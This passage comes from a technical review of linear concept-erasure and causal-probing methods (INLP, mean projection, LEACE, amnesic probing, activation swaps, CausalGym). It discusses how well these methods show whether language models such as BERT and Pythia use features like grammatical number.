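3. Train a new probe on the projected activations.
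4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Each round removes one direction when there are two classes. With more classes, the probe has a weight vector for each class, so a round can remove up to one direction per class. Each round's directions are at right angles to those from earlier rounds, so a single projection at the end can remove them all.

INLP can remove much more than the feature. In the example with noise, the first round leaves both units equal to y/2 + n. A new probe still gets 75% of cases right, so a second round removes the only direction left, and n disappears along with y. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each projection also shrinks the activations, which approach zero after enough rounds.

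Choosing a better direction to remove can avoid many rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes mean projection, which removes the direction between the class means. One such projection prevented linear prediction of gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of other words less.

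### A closed formula for erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the classes have different average activations. This holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the log loss of a logistic probe.

One half of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, replacing each activation with its class average cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If all classes have the same average, this replacement gives the predictor the same input every time, so it can do no better than a constant prediction.

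Many transformations make the class averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear one, with a constant allowed, that changes the activations least in mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions that are correlated with the label after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a feature with two values, and if the covariance matrix Σ of the activations is invertible, this simplifies to

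r(h) = h − δ × (v · (h − μ)) / (v · δ), where v = Σ⁻¹δ

The formula measures the feature along v, a direction that takes noise into account, and subtracts that amount along δ, the difference between the means. Single-direction ablation uses w for both steps. The table shows the result of each method on the example with noise.

| Method | Activations afterwards | Best linear accuracy for y | Mean squared change |
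|---|---|---|---|
| none | (y + n, n) | 100% | 0 |
| probe's direction removed | (y/2 + n, y/2 + n) | 75% | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% | 3 |
| mean projection | (0, n) | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 50% | 1 |

### What linear erasure leaves behind

A feature can remain in the activations in a form that linear probes can't read. When Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. In the earlier example, where a layer encodes grammatical number in whether two units have the same sign, LEACE would have no effect because the class averages are already equal.

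*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even a linear score can have an informative AUC when the class means are equal. Suppose a unit is always 0 after singular subjects. After plural subjects, it is −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but classifying every value below −0.5 as plural and the rest as singular is right 87.5% of the time if the classes are balanced.

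The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a probe might be unable to read gender across all professions but still able to read it among nurses. Similarly, a probe might be unable to read number across all sentences but still able to read it in those with an attractor, where number matters most.

A language model has many non-linear layers, so it may be able to use information that a linear probe can't read. Erasing a feature at one layer therefore does not guarantee that later layers lack it. Belrose and colleagues address this with "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer in turn.

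### Amnesic probing of BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed each property from BERT's final hidden states and passed the result to its word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. The intact model was right about 94% of the time. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

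| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without property | Word accuracy, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
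| Phrase end | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A dependency label gives a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels, parts of speech and named entities are important for word prediction. The evidence is good for parts of speech but weak for dependency labels. To remove dependency labels, they removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which left almost nothing. Removing random directions as a control did nearly as much damage. When they hid the word to be predicted, accuracy was 4.67% both after removing dependency labels and in the control.

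Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the word-prediction layer doesn't need. Removing this information slightly improved accuracy. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as the researchers suggest.

The intact model predicted the hidden word correctly 57% of the time, and removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered this to 33%. The loss was mostly in grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the examples the researchers inspected, the model predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". This pattern is more convincing than the overall drop because losing part-of-speech information should produce such errors.

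### Does readability predict importance?

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property it reads (p = 0.871). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they compared only six properties and used raw accuracy, which is a poor basis for comparison. Always guessing the most common label scores 86% on named entities but 11% on dependency labels. Ranking the properties by how much the probe improves on that guess gives a rank correlation of about 0.77 with the drop in word accuracy.

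That correlation is hard to interpret too, because the drop was always larger when more directions were removed, and the number removed ranged from 738 for dependency labels to 22 for phrase ends. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make it hard to say which property matters more. Their results show that a readable property can be unnecessary at a given layer, but not that readability and importance are unrelated in general.

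*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated amnesic probing with more precise erasure, comparing INLP with mean projection and LEACE in three cases. In two of them, removing random directions did more harm than INLP, so the INLP results gave no evidence that the model used the property. With mean projection or LEACE, the random control never did more harm than the erasure. The two methods gave very similar results, and the paper recommends starting with mean projection because it takes less compute.

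### Refitting the probe

Jiang tested how often single-direction ablation removes its target. The three tasks were artificial: tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far (parity), combining permutations of three items, and counting how many brackets are open. The main experiments used small four-layer networks of five kinds, including transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, a newer recurrent design. Each kind was trained four times on each task, for a total of 60 runs.

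After one direction had gone, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. Jiang then removed whole subspaces with INLP and measured

relative drop = (intact accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (intact accuracy − chance)

Removing one direction lowered performance on parity and permutations by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace lowered performance by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 3.9%. The single-direction drops on parity are much larger in an appendix, about 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the contrast may be less sharp than it appears in the main text.

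Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and removed up to 256 of the 768 dimensions in a layer:

| Model and task | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Relative drop | Relative drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, parity | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Mamba, parity | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.013 |
| Pythia, brackets | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.918 | 0.418 |
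| Mamba, brackets | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.713 | 0.103 |

The parity results show the contrast most clearly, because random subspaces did almost no damage there. However, erasure was usually incomplete, as the probe fell to chance (0.5 for parity and 0.09 for brackets) in only four of the 16 runs. Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds on the damage complete erasure would do. The drops also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

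These experiments are much better evidence against single-direction ablation than about how models use linguistic features. Jiang erased the answer the network had to output, and on parity and permutations usually erased it from the network's last layer. Little more than the output layer follows, so removing all linear information about the answer there should almost inevitably destroy performance. A subject's number is different, because the model has to carry it to another word and use it to choose the verb form. The study is also a single-author preprint, and none of its tasks involves natural language.

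Refitting a probe after ablation takes little compute and would be useful in any study of agreement. If a researcher removes a number direction and the model still chooses the right verb form, a new probe can show whether information about number remains.

### Where a feature is readable and where it matters

On the bracket task, the layer where the probe worked best differed from the layer where the model used the feature most in all three pretrained models. Jiang found this by removing the probe's direction at each layer in turn. Researchers often assume that the two layers are the same.

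| Model | Layer with best probe | Relative drop there | Layer with largest drop | Relative drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

Mamba is the most convincing case because the difference between its layers is large compared with the variation between runs. The largest drops have standard deviations of about 19 to 23 points, so the difference for Pythia-160M could easily be noise. On parity, the best probe and the largest drop were in the same layer of Pythia-160M.

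This comparison relies on single-direction ablation, which Jiang's own results show is a poor test of whether a model needs a feature. The method measures how sensitive the model is to one linear form of the feature at each layer. Ablation at a layer could cause only a small drop because the model has finished using the feature, or because the layer contains other copies of it.

Elazar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in BERT by removing whole subspaces. With the target word hidden, a probe could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing this information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. With the word visible, a probe could read them with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing the information did the most damage at layer 11.

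Later layers could also restore what INLP had removed. When the word was visible, removing part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only about 6 to 13 points. If removing a feature at an early layer has little effect, the model may therefore have rebuilt the feature from non-linear traces rather than not used it.

A model can also use information that probes can barely read. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects in images. In the middle layers, copying an object's activations from one image to another could change the predicted count, even though probes could barely read the count from those activations. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from the object's activations, but copying them had no effect.

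Readability and sensitivity can also change at different times during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the gradients of Pythia's training loss were concentrated in a probe's subspace, compared with a control probe's. For most of 12 features, this concentration first peaked before the feature's readability rose fastest. Like the gradient scores for truthfulness features, this early peak doesn't show that the model needed the feature at that point.

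### When the probe learns the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe is a poor guide to which information to remove. Even when the intended feature would be enough for perfect accuracy, a probe tends to use other features correlated with it. Removing what the probe reads can therefore leave some of the target information in place and remove other information instead.

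Suppose that, in the invented layer, every plural noun in the probe's training data refers to a person and every singular one to a thing, as with "boys" (2, 0) and "car" (−2, 0). The probe learns to use only unit 1, which mixes number with "living". Removing the probe's direction sets unit 1 to zero, and a linear probe can then recover either feature with 75% accuracy on all four nouns. If the model now makes errors, the loss of either feature could be the cause.

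More precise erasure doesn't solve this problem, because the training data don't distinguish number from "living". "Boys" and "car" are identical once unit 1 is zero, so INLP would stop there, and LEACE would also change only unit 1. The best remedy for number is balanced data, with singular and plural subjects equally common among people and things and with all four combinations of subject and attractor.

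Elazar and colleagues tried to detect such collateral damage. After erasing a property, they gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property could explain the original drop. With the target word visible, accuracy returned to 97.3% after they erased the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% after they erased dependency labels, so the second erasure must have removed other information too. Recovery is less conclusive than failure to recover, because retraining and correct labels can help even an intact model. In the 2025 comparison, models recovered better after mean projection or LEACE than after INLP, which suggests that the first two methods do less collateral damage.

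Another approach protects the information needed for the task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a method that erases a feature linearly but keeps the covariance between the activations and a task label. This can't help in a basic agreement test, where the subject's number determines the correct verb form, because the information to protect is also the information to erase.

A stricter control than random directions would also help. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) used one in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, which tested the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They averaged the representations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, then removed the direction of this average from the representation of another sentence with that sequence. This made the representations of sentences with matching syntax much less similar. As a control, they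 removed the average for a different sequence. This generally had a smaller effect, although the effect was unexpectedly strong in the middle layers under one of their two ways of representing sentences.

They isolated meaning similarly, by averaging translations of a sentence into six languages. Removing meaning hardly affected the similarity of sentences with the same syntax, but removing syntax had a stronger effect on measures of meaning. This method therefore only partly separates syntax from meaning. The study measured similarity between representations, so it doesn't show how the ablations would affect the model's predictions.

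### Swapping a feature instead of deleting it

Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number from BERT's activations and tested whether the model could still choose the right verb form. They concluded that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number, and that it encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. A direction learned from nouns could therefore miss the number information at the verb's position.

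Researchers can also give the model the opposite number instead of none. To do this along a direction a (of length 1), they take the component from a second sentence s and put it into the original sentence b:

h′ = h_b + (h_s · a − h_b · a)a

In the invented layer, replacing the value of "boys" (2, 0) along the number direction with that of "boy" gives (0, 2), the normal activations for "boy". This swap needs no neutral value, and the predicted effect is clear, since the model should now prefer the singular verb. Giulianelli and colleagues had earlier used a probe to change activations in a similar way, but they moved them towards the correct label instead of the opposite one.

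In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) altered BERT's encoding of subject number, which predictably changed the verb forms it chose. The encoding was at the subject in the first layer and at the verb in the last, but it was spread over several words in the middle layers. A probe or ablation that covers only one word could therefore miss much of it there.

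A successful swap can also be misleading. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that a swap can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. For example, suppose unit 1 is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars but has no effect on the output, while unit 2 is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Replacing a plural's component along the diagonal between the two units with a singular's turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The output changes because unit 2 has changed, although the model never uses this diagonal direction to represent number.

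### Probe directions against directions trained for effect

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared ways of finding a direction to swap. It used 29 grammatical tasks, including agreement, and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In a typical pair, "The author near the senators" should lead to "is" and "The authors near the senators" to "are". Swapping along a good direction makes the model prefer "are" after the first phrase.

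Logistic probes and differences between class means find a direction without using the model's output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction so that the swap makes the desired word as likely as possible. The researchers trained every method on 400 pairs per task and tested it on 100 others. They measured how far the swap changed the log-odds between the two continuations. For each layer they used the most effective word position, then averaged over layers and tasks.

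A method trained to change the output might succeed without finding anything the model normally uses. To check this, Arora and colleagues adapted the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, replacing the two continuations with the irrelevant words "dog" and "give". Their selectivity score is the method's effect on the real task minus its effect on this control task.

| Model | DAS: effect | Probe: effect | Means: effect | Random: effect | DAS: selectivity | Probe: selectivity | Means: selectivity |
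|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 0.03 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| Pythia-410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 0.05 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Pythia-1b | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 0.03 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 0.01 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

Swapping activations along a probe's direction in Pythia-1b multiplies the odds of the other continuation by about 39, while a random direction has almost no effect. This is good evidence that probes often find directions that affect the model's output, even though they are trained without using it. DAS has a far larger effect, but it also works well on the arbitrary words, and probes are more selective in every model from 160 million parameters up. DAS also found directions with an effect in a newly initialised model, which could not yet have learned any grammar.

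Linear discriminant analysis, which also learns from labelled examples, barely did better than random directions. It uses the direction v from the LEACE formula, which is good for reading a feature despite noise but may be poor for changing it. Moving activations along v may shift them very little in the direction where the classes differ. Also, 400 examples are few for estimating the covariances that v depends on.
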